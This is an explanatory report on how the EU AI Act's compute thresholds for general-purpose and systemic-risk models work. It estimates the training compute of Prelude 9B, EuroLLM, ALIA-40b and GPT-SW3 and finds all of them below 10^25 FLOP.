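# Training compute of European public language models and the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold

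## What does the AI Act say about training compute, and which European public models are in question?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers AI systems with a particular use, such as sorting job applications, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other firms' products. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the usual example. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market has some duties under the Act, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. The Act's main numerical test for systemic risk is the amount of computation used to train the model.

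The EU and several European governments have funded their own language models through projects including OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM, ALIA, Apertus and GPT-SW3. One of these models could fall into the Act's strictest class if its training compute is high enough, or if the European Commission places it there regardless of compute.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and software adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. This process consists of additions and multiplications. One such operation on two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that training takes. (FLOPS, which means operations per second, measures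 how fast a chip is.) Training compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, times the number of tokens, D. For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a dense model with one billion parameters on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

### The two compute figures

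The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act itself. The guidelines explain how the Commission, which alone enforces this chapter, interprets the law. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt. That is roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data, and the Act's preamble gives a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission had proposed a lower value in its public consultation, when several of its reference examples fell below 10^23. It decided that these models were not typical of what the Act should cover, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

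This criterion is only indicative. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below 10^23 FLOP can exceptionally be one. The guidelines also do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Still, there is little doubt that a broad multilingual language model with several billion parameters is general-purpose. By the six-FLOP rule, a model with nine billion parameters passes 10^23 FLOP after about 1.9 trillion tokens.

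The law itself sets the higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, which is a hundred times the lower one. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer with 15 trillion tokens of training text would need a dense model of about 110 billion parameters to reach the threshold. In an earlier Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. It added that only a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk.

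The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of simplifications. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 51* page. The same article requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

### A presumption and two routes

Under Article 51(1) of the AI Act, a model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for these, presuming that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Second, the Commission can designate a model that it decides has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. It can do this on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the scientific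 panel, a group of independent experts.

A provider (roughly, whoever develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name) can rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, and may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model lags behind the leading models despite its compute. The Commission expects evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, along with details of the model's size, data and training methods. It does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption, because in its view a model with good mitigations still poses risks that someone has to keep mitigating. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case, and a provider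 whose argument succeeds is free of them only from the day it learns of the decision.

Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but Article 51 does not presume that a model below that threshold is harmless. Read literally, the first route to systemic-risk status, Article 51(1)(a), is open to such a model too, since it refers to evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" and does not mention compute. However, the Commission has yet to specify those tools through further legislation. Until it does, under its guidelines, the compute threshold is the only thing that obliges a developer training from scratch to notify the Commission. In practice, a public model below 10^25 FLOP would therefore get the status only by designation.

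### What the status adds, and from when

Article 55 places four further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider is ordinarily exempt from some duties if it releases a model under a genuinely free licence, publishes its parameters and does not charge for it. Such a provider need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to firms that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative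 there, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Systemic-risk status removes these exemptions. The Commission accepts that risk mitigation may be harder after an open release, so a provider may have to do it beforehand.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require risk mitigation, impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps these powers for when dialogue is not enough. Providers of models that were already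 on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, still shows that deadline.

### The five projects

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. Charles University in Prague coordinates it and the company AMD Silo AI co-leads it, according to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* page gives its budget as €37.4 million, and the EU's Digital Europe Programme co-funds it. Its first official model, and its largest so far, is Prelude 9B, a dense model with nine billion parameters. The consortium trained it on the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna and released it on 3 December 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Prelude 9B* (2026).

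EuroLLM is a separate, smaller collaboration whose members include the University of Edinburgh and Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. It has received funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Its largest model, EuroLLM-22B, has 22 billion parameters and dates from December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

ALIA is the Spanish government's family of models for Spanish and the country's other official languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center develops the models with public money on its own supercomputer, MareNostrum 5. The largest model in the first release, in January 2025, was ALIA-40b, with 40 billion parameters.

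Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, using public research money and the centre's Alps supercomputer. They released two versions in September 2025, the larger with 70 billion parameters.

GPT-SW3, the oldest of the five, is a family of models for Swedish and the other Nordic languages. It comes from AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, which gets much of its funding from the state innovation agency Vinnova. The developers trained the largest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University donated by the private Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation.

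The projects overlap, since OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM worked together on a synthetic multilingual training dataset and AI Sweden is a partner in OpenEuroLLM. Their budgets are a poor guide to how much they can train, because public supercomputing centres grant them much of their computing power directly as machine time, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). EuroLLM, for example, has a grant of two million GPU-hours on the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, as the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* reports. Judged by budget alone, OpenEuroLLM would seem unable to reach the threshold, since its €37.4 million is of the same order as the Commission's estimate for a single run at 10^25 FLOP.

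ALIA-40b and GPT-SW3 came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply, to the extent that the Act covers them. EuroLLM-22B, Apertus and Prelude came out later, so their providers have no such grace period.

It is safer to assume that the Act covers all five projects, at least for models that businesses are free to use, although some of its wording suggests that it might not cover free models from universities and public institutes. It exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and it defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". OpenEuroLLM presents Prelude as a research foundation for further training and warns against using it as a chatbot. But the exemption requires research to be the sole purpose, and the EU's page on the project, the Strategic Technologies for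 Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, includes uptake by European businesses and startups in the project's aims. Under the Act, commercial activity can also be free of charge and a public authority can be a provider, and the Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. OpenEuroLLM seems to have concluded that the Act applies, since Cornelißen notes that Prelude's documentation includes the training-data summary that the Act requires.

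It is less obvious who would have to answer to the Commission for a consortium's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator is usually the provider, which for OpenEuroLLM would be Charles University. However, the consortium itself might be the provider, and the Commission decides case by case.

The AI Act applies to Apertus even though Switzerland is not in the EU, because it covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A model that people in the EU can download meets that description. The developers of Apertus do not need a representative in the EU as long as the model qualifies for the open-source exemptions, but they would need one if it had systemic-risk status.

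## How is training compute counted and estimated?

An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explains which computation counts toward the threshold and how to estimate it. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate enough and describes two, one based on the model's architecture and one based on the hardware. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B is a good example because the consortium has published almost all of the inputs needed for the estimate.

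### What counts

The threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. According to the Act's preamble, this includes work done to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training (the long main run on a large body of text), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, however, it counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters. A model can therefore have two training-compute figures under the same guidelines, and only the cumulative one is compared with the systemic-risk threshold.

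Synthetic data is text that a model has written, rephrased or translated. If a developer trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including any output it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but must count the compute for all 100. A developer that starts from an existing model's parameters, or merges several models into one, must also count the compute used to produce the original models.

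The Commission leaves out several kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that only measure the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming
- research that helps only through what the developers learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- training a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output
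- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory.

The research exclusion covers a lot of what a public project does. For example, in *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) trained several small models to compare sources of training text. Each model had 2.15 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP per model. None of this compute counts towards a later model that uses only the findings about data.

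The distillation exclusion is more questionable because the Act uses compute as a proxy for capabilities. A small model that learns from a very strong one can become much more capable than expected from its own training compute, but the compute used to train the strong model is not counted in the small model's total. The compute used to generate text for the small model's training does count, unless that text is public.

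### When the estimate is due, and how exact it must be

A developer should estimate training compute before the main run starts. The European Commission, following the Act's preamble, reasons that large runs need planning and an advance allocation of computing power, so a developer can know beforehand whether it will cross the threshold. This is especially true of public projects, which have to apply for machine time. If the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts at that point, possibly months before the model is finished.

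A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must track its compute during training and afterwards. The Commission treats the developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so each round of fine-tuning adds to the total, even after release. Separate rules apply when someone else modifies the model.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement. This margin was new in the final guidelines, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison with the earlier draft. Developers must also document their assumptions, and a notification must give the compute to two significant figures and describe the method.

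With a 30% margin of error, a developer that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP might have reached the 10^25 threshold, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 might have stayed just below it. For developers in that range, the Commission's test is whether the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold.

### The architecture method: six FLOP per parameter per token

For large dense models, the Commission uses the six-FLOP rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission takes the rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper on how performance improves with model size, data and compute.

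The factor of six comes from counting the operations each parameter requires per token. Most parameters are weights in large matrices. When the model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by one input number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, so this "forward pass" takes about 2N FLOP per token.

The software then works backwards through the model. For each weight, it calculates how the prediction error changes with the weight itself, which determines how to adjust it, and with the weight's input, which is used in the preceding layer's calculation. Each of these two results again takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token. Together the two passes take 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for the whole run. Adjusting the weights adds very little computation because it happens only once per batch of text,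 which for Prelude is 8.4 million tokens.

The formula leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Most of attention's matrices are ordinary parameters, which the formula counts, but the comparisons between tokens are not. The compute they require grows with the context length, the amount of text that the model processes at once. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open language model for code, derives this compute. The comparisons involve two multiplications between large matrices. With the backward pass, these take 12 × context length × width FLOP per token in each layer, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Half of the comparisons are unnecessary because each token only needs to be related to earlier ones. Skipping them leaves 6 × context length × width × number of layers FLOP per token.

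*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats the extra compute for attention as relatively small when the model's width is greater than a twelfth of the context length. The Commission repeats the test in a footnote but compares the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width, apparently by mistake. Any model with billions of parameters passes the Commission's version, even if it processes texts so long that attention accounts for most of the compute.

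6ND also omits recomputation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again during the backward pass. In the extreme case, this repeats the entire forward pass and raises the number of operations from 6N to 8N per token. The Commission excludes recomputation, so 6ND does not need to be adjusted for it.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N has to be the number of parameters used per token, not the total. The Commission offers 6ND only for dense models, but its more general formula, the number of passes times the operations in each pass, leads to the same result. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 20 billion per token takes roughly as much compute per token as a dense model with 20 billion. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore have far more parameters than a dense model trained on the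 same number of tokens before it reaches the threshold.

### Prelude 9B by the architecture method

In Prelude's model card, OpenEuroLLM gives a total of 9,094,607,872 parameters and a plan of 1,192,093 training steps. Each step covers 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 8,388,608 tokens. That makes 10.0 trillion tokens, the same total as in the consortium's release announcement. The Commission's formula then yields:

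6 × 9.095 × 10^9 × 1.000 × 10^13 ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 5.5% of the threshold. To reach 10^25 FLOP, OpenEuroLLM would have had to train the same model on 183 trillion tokens.

The formula slightly overstates the compute that Prelude's parameters require, because about 1.07 billion of them are in the input embedding table. This table holds 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the software only looks up the right row, with no multiplication. The output head, an equally large table at the other end of the model, does need a full matrix multiplication to turn the model's final result into a score for every possible next token. Each table makes up almost 12% of Prelude's parameters because the model has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, meant to suit many European languages.

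Researchers differ on whether to count the input table and the output head in N, the number of parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) leaves out the input table and includes the output head, which fits the model's arithmetic best. By that definition, Prelude took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* excludes both, which would give 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, too low for a model with such a large output head.

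Attention adds further compute. Prelude has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, and its main run used a context length of 4,096. The addition is therefore 6 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 36, or about 3.6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, and 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP for the run.

| What the estimate includes | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters (the Commission's formula) | 5.46 × 10^10 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5% |
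| All parameters except the input table | 4.81 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| All except the input table, plus attention | 5.17 × 10^10 | 5.2 × 10^23 | 5.2% |
| All parameters, plus attention | 5.82 × 10^10 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 5.8% |

The third row is probably the most accurate. The simple formula comes within about 5% of it because counting the input table and ignoring attention are errors that partly offset each other. For a model of this kind, the differences between these versions are well within the Commission's 30% margin.

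These figures cover the main run only. OpenEuroLLM afterwards extended Prelude's context length from 4,096 tokens to about 262,000, according to the release announcement. At that length, attention takes 2.3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, over four times the compute for all the parameters. Prelude then fails the original test for ignoring attention, because its width of 4,096 is far below a twelfth of the context length (about 21,800), but it still passes the Commission's version. Developers normally extend the context using a small fraction of the tokens in the main run. To reach the threshold, OpenEuroLLM would have had to train Prelude on about 34 trillion tokens at full length, more than three times as many as in the main run.

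The consortium was also still preparing a version that follows instructions when it released the base model. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, a lot for this purpose, would add 1% to Prelude's total at the original context length. Reinforcement learning would take more compute per token, since the model also has to generate the answers it learns from.

### The hardware method, and what it can check

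The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of that speed they achieved). In one of the European Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips. The Commission puts an A100's peak speed at 300 trillion FLOP per second and assumes 50% utilisation. The total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP.

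A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. A developer should use the peak speed for the format it trained in, although the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

Utilisation is the weak point of this method, as another of the Commission's examples shows. A language model with one billion parameters took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, again assuming 50% utilisation. That is more than Prelude, which has nine times as many parameters. The smaller model would have had to train on 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute under the six-FLOP rule, but none of the Commission's other language models trained on more than 36 trillion. Either its real utilisation was far below 50%, or the GPU-hours included much more than ordinary training.

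The word "utilisation" can also mislead, because monitoring software often uses it to mean the share of time a chip was busy. Idahl and colleagues report 85% to 95% utilisation for some small translation models, but the speeds they give imply only a few trillion FLOP per second, a tiny fraction of what such chips can do. A developer that put the busy-time figure into the Commission's formula would greatly overestimate its training compute.

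OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on 1,024 of the Leonardo supercomputer's GPUs, about 7% of the total. *LEONARDO* (2023), a technical description of the machine, lists 13,824 custom A100s. Prelude's model card does not give the running time.

A plan for a similar model on the same machine gives a rough estimate of Prelude's training time. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt*, a project page on synthetic data, projects that a model with eight billion parameters and one trillion training tokens will need 100,000 A100 hours. This works out at 133 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 44% of the Commission's peak speed. At the same rate, Prelude would have taken about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which is 46 days on 1,024 chips. The 44% is plausible, but this is not an independent check, since the speed and the GPU-hours are both calculated using 6ND. The run's actual speed and duration can be found in the public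 training logs, which track its throughput.

The dates allow a rougher check that does not require parameter or token counts. OpenEuroLLM gives the end of 2025 as Prelude's knowledge cutoff, the date of its most recent training data, so the run probably did not start before 2026. If all 1,024 chips had run without a break from 1 January until the model came out on 3 December, at 50% utilisation, they would have performed 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even this unrealistically long run would have used less than half the threshold.

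### The translated data in Prelude's mix

About a fifth of Prelude's training text is in languages other than English, and some of that text comes from MultiSynt/MT, a synthetic dataset that OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM built together. Idahl and colleagues made it by machine-translating about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. They used the 9-billion-parameter version of the translation model Tower+ for 16 languages, the 72-billion-parameter version for five, and much smaller models, with at most about 230 million parameters, for all 36.

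The dataset is free to download under a licence that waives the makers' rights in it. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to produce the translations therefore does not count towards Prelude's training compute. The compute used to train on them does count, and the 10 trillion tokens already include the translations.

The Commission may not have meant to exempt synthetic data that a developer makes for itself. Its reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". That makes sense for text that a developer finds on the web, but a developer should recognise its own translations. Still, the guidelines do not exclude such data from the exemption or specify how early it has to be public, so a developer can lower its compute count by publishing its synthetic data.

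If the translations did count, they would add fairly little compute under the architecture method. Generating text needs only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, though the model has to process the English original as well as generate the translation. The smaller Tower+ model processed about 1.6 trillion tokens of input and generated 1.7 trillion, which took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The larger one processed and generated about 0.5 trillion each, which took another 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The small models generated 4.8 trillion tokens but probably took less than 10^22 FLOP. Including all of this would raise Prelude's total to about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is the same order of magnitude.

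The hardware method could give a much larger figure. Idahl and colleagues put the Tower+ runs at 3.1 million A100 hours, nearly three times the about 1.1 million that Prelude's main run would have needed. At 50% utilisation, 3.1 million hours would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times the architecture estimate.

Most of this gap probably comes from the utilisation assumption, because chips usually generate text much less efficiently than they train. The 9-billion-parameter model generated about 1,000 tokens per second on each GPU and the 72-billion-parameter model about 400, which is 6% and 19% of peak speed, counting only output. But at those speeds, generating all the published Tower+ translations would have taken about 850,000 GPU-hours, not 3.1 million. The larger number is close to OpenEuroLLM's total grant of three million hours, and the project had planned to use half of it for experiments,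 evaluation and assessing existing data. The 3.1 million may therefore include research that the Commission would not count in any case, but discarded translations would count if the dataset were private.

If the full 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP is counted as an upper bound for synthetic data, Prelude's total would be 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Synthetic data could therefore quadruple the count, raising it from the order of 10^23 to 10^24, but the total would still be less than a quarter of the threshold. Even at 100% utilisation, which no real workload achieves, it would be 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

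When OpenEuroLLM released Prelude, it had not yet published the text used for annealing, the last phase of training. According to the release announcement, the consortium was still packaging it. If annealing is the same as the "cooldown" in the model card, it covers the final 20% of the run, or about two trillion tokens. The compute used to generate any synthetic text in this data that is not available elsewhere would count toward Prelude's training compute, at least until the consortium publishes the text. Generating all two trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model would have taken about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the threshold.

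## How much compute went into EuroLLM, ALIA and GPT-SW3?

ALIA-40b took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 24% of the threshold. That is over four times as much as EuroLLM-22B, which used the second most. GPT-SW3 used less than 1% of the threshold. All of these models are dense, so the Commission's formula, 6ND, applies directly. The parameters, tokens and hardware in the table were published by the developers, and the last two columns are calculated.

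| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Hardware | 6ND, in FLOP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1.657 billion | 4.0 trillion | 256 H100s | 4.0 × 10^22 | 0.4% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 9.153 billion | 4.04 trillion | 400 H100s | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.2% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.639 billion | 4.1 trillion | 400 H100s | 5.6 × 10^23 | 5.6% |
| ALIA-40b | 40.434 billion | 9.83 trillion | 512 to 2,048 H100s | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% |
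| GPT-SW3 40B | 40 billion | 0.372 trillion | 160 A100s | 8.9 × 10^22 | 0.9% |

D is the number of tokens processed in training, so text used twice counts twice. For both ALIA and GPT-SW3, D is larger than the number of tokens the developers had collected.

### EuroLLM

The EuroLLM team trained all three of its models on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, with a budget of about four trillion tokens each. For the smallest, from 2024, *EuroLLM* (Martins, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.657 billion parameters and four trillion tokens, which makes 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP. This is below even the lower criterion of 10^23 FLOP. The team also compared two versions of the model, trained with different schedules for how strongly each batch of text adjusts the parameters. Such experiments do not count towards the total, and a second full run would only have brought it to 8.0 × 10^22 FLOP.

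For the 9-billion-parameter model, Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *EuroLLM-9B*, divide the training into phases of 3.6 trillion, 400 billion and 40 billion tokens, with better text in the later phases. The sum is 4.04 trillion:

6 × 9.153 × 10^9 × 4.04 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The 22-billion-parameter model had the same first two phases but a longer third one. utter-project's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B*, from the account that publishes the project's models, gives 100 billion tokens for it. That agrees with the technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which describes 60 billion extra tokens of books and code, added so that the model could learn to handle longer texts. With 4.1 trillion tokens in all, the result is:

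6 × 22.639 × 10^9 × 4.1 × 10^12 ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The technical report lists 54 layers and the model card lists 56. The other published dimensions give 22.64 billion parameters with 54 layers and 23.4 billion with 56, so 54 is almost certainly right. With 54 layers, counting attention, including in the long-text phase, adds about 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP to the simple estimate, and leaving out the input table removes 1.9 × 10^22. The resulting estimate is 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, within 4% of the simple one.

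The chip count gives a rough check. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second (the Commission's example implies slightly less). At 50% utilisation, 400 H100s would have taken 32 days to train EuroLLM-22B and about 19 months to reach the threshold. EuroLLM-22B came out only a year after EuroLLM-9B, which was trained on the same number of chips.

Post-training compute is harder to estimate because the team reports the amount of data in examples, not tokens. It fine-tuned the 22B model for five passes over about 10.6 million examples. Assuming 1,000 tokens per example, this would be 53 billion tokens and 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1% of the main run. At most, if every example filled the model's whole context of 32,768 tokens, fine-tuning would have taken 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, including attention, and total training compute would be 9% of the threshold.

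For some of the fine-tuning examples, other open models generated several candidate answers and a separate model selected from them. The team published the dataset, but under the Commission's rules the compute used to generate rejected answers may still count. Even generating ten 1,000-token answers for every example with a 70-billion-parameter model would have taken only 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The EuroLLM team did not build its larger models from the parameters of the smaller ones, so each model's compute is counted separately. Together, the three main training runs used 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the threshold. The team has since extended EuroLLM-9B's context and fine-tuned it again, which adds to that model's total. If the extension took another 100 billion tokens, as in the last phase of the 22B model's training, it added about 2.5% to the 9B model's compute.

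The EuroLLM team still presents the 22B model as its flagship. The University of Edinburgh says the next step is to extend the model to speech, images and video. If the team starts from the existing parameters, the new model's training compute will include the 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP already used for the 22B model.

### ALIA

The published token count for ALIA-40b has grown because the Barcelona Supercomputing Center released the model before finishing its training. At the launch in January 2025, the centre said in *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (Science|Business) that it had trained the model on 6.9 trillion tokens over more than eight months and would continue to 9.2 trillion. The announcement uses "billion" in the Spanish sense of a million million, so reading it as an English billion would give a compute figure a thousand times too low.

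A month later, the centre's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gave a figure of about nine trillion tokens for a run still in progress. The 40-billion-parameter model in the centre's Salamandra family has exactly as many parameters as ALIA-40b (40,433,885,184). The finished base model was trained on 9.37 trillion tokens, most of them repeats, according to the *ALIA-40b Model Card*. The centre made 1.6 passes through a collection of 2.4 trillion tokens, then replaced part of it and made two passes through the new version, which had 2.68 trillion. Those passes account for 9.2 trillion of the total.

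The centre then trained the model on another 424 billion tokens of high-quality text and used 39 billion more to extend its context window. This brings the total to 9.83 trillion tokens, the figure in *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, the model card for a 2026 version by the centre's language technology unit (BSC-LT).

| Stage of ALIA-40b | Tokens read | 6ND, in FLOP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
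| First release, January 2025 | 6.9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% |
| Finished base model | 9.37 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% |
| Base of the 2026 version | 9.83 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% |

BSC-LT describes the 2026 version as the latest release in the family. It is an improved chat version of the same 40-billion-parameter model, so its fine-tuning compute adds to that model's total, but only slightly. The fine-tuning used 714,000 conversations, then about 70,000 pairs of better and worse answers, on at most 48 GPUs. If the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, the first stage would have taken less than 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than 0.01% of the model's total.

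Here too, the technical report and the model cards give different numbers of layers, 40 and 48. The difference would matter more than EuroLLM's, because 40 layers would mean only 34.4 billion parameters and 15% less compute. Given the other published dimensions, each layer has 754,974,720 weights in its large matrices. Together, 48 layers, the two vocabulary tables and a few small terms add up to 40,433,885,184, exactly the published total, so the 40 must be a mistake. Attention adds about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and leaving out the input table removes 1.2 × 10^23, so the detailed estimate is again 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

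The hardware method puts the training compute much less clearly below the threshold. In February 2025 the centre estimated that training would take about 215 days. The number of GPUs varied because other researchers were also using the machine. The technical report mentions switches between 2,048 and 512, while the model card lists 1,024 and 2,048. The next table shows how much compute 215 days would give at each of these GPU counts. The last column shows the utilisation at which the run would have processed exactly nine trillion tokens, the plan at the time.

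| GPUs running throughout | GPU-hours | FLOP at 50% utilisation | Utilisation that fits nine trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.6 million | 4.8 × 10^24 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 5.3 million | 9.5 × 10^24 | 11% |
| 2,048 | 10.6 million | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6% |

The centre's smaller models show that the Commission's usual assumption of 50% GPU utilisation is too high for its training runs. The centre trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12.9 trillion tokens in 49 days, mostly on 512 GPUs, which works out at about 28% utilisation. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens in 36 days with 256 GPUs, at about 22% utilisation. Assuming 50% utilisation and the largest GPU count would put ALIA-40b's training compute at almost twice the threshold.

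Even with this correction, 2,048 GPUs running for 215 days at 28% utilisation would have performed 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The hardware figures alone therefore do not rule out that ALIA-40b crossed it.

With that much compute, the centre could have trained the model on about 43 trillion tokens, or 16 passes through its collection, but it reports only about three and a half passes. It is more likely that the run had far fewer than 2,048 GPUs for much of the time, used them less efficiently than the smaller runs did, or both. The row for 512 GPUs fits well, since its 23% efficiency is in the range of the smaller models, though the model card suggests that the run often had more GPUs.

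Calendar time would be an even worse basis for estimating compute than the planned 215 days, because the cluster was new when training began. Hardware failures interrupted the runs, and once the machine had opened to other users, each restarted job had to queue. By January 2025, the model had trained on 6.9 trillion tokens in eight months, whereas the plan implied nine trillion in seven. The centre will have job records from which it could calculate the GPU-hours, but it would still need to measure utilisation. For a model like this, 6ND is simpler and more accurate.

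### GPT-SW3

GPT-SW3 is now mainly of historical interest. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-SW3*, describe six models with between 126 million and 40 billion parameters. They had collected about 320 billion tokens in the Nordic languages, English and four programming languages. One pass through these would have taken the largest model 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP. However, they continued training after the first pass, up to 372.2 billion tokens, which gives:

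6 × 40 × 10^9 × 3.722 × 10^11 ≈ 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP

The parameter count is rounded. The published dimensions (48 layers and a width of 8,192) give between 39 and 40 billion parameters, depending on whether the model uses one vocabulary table or two, so the rounding changes the estimate by at most 2%.

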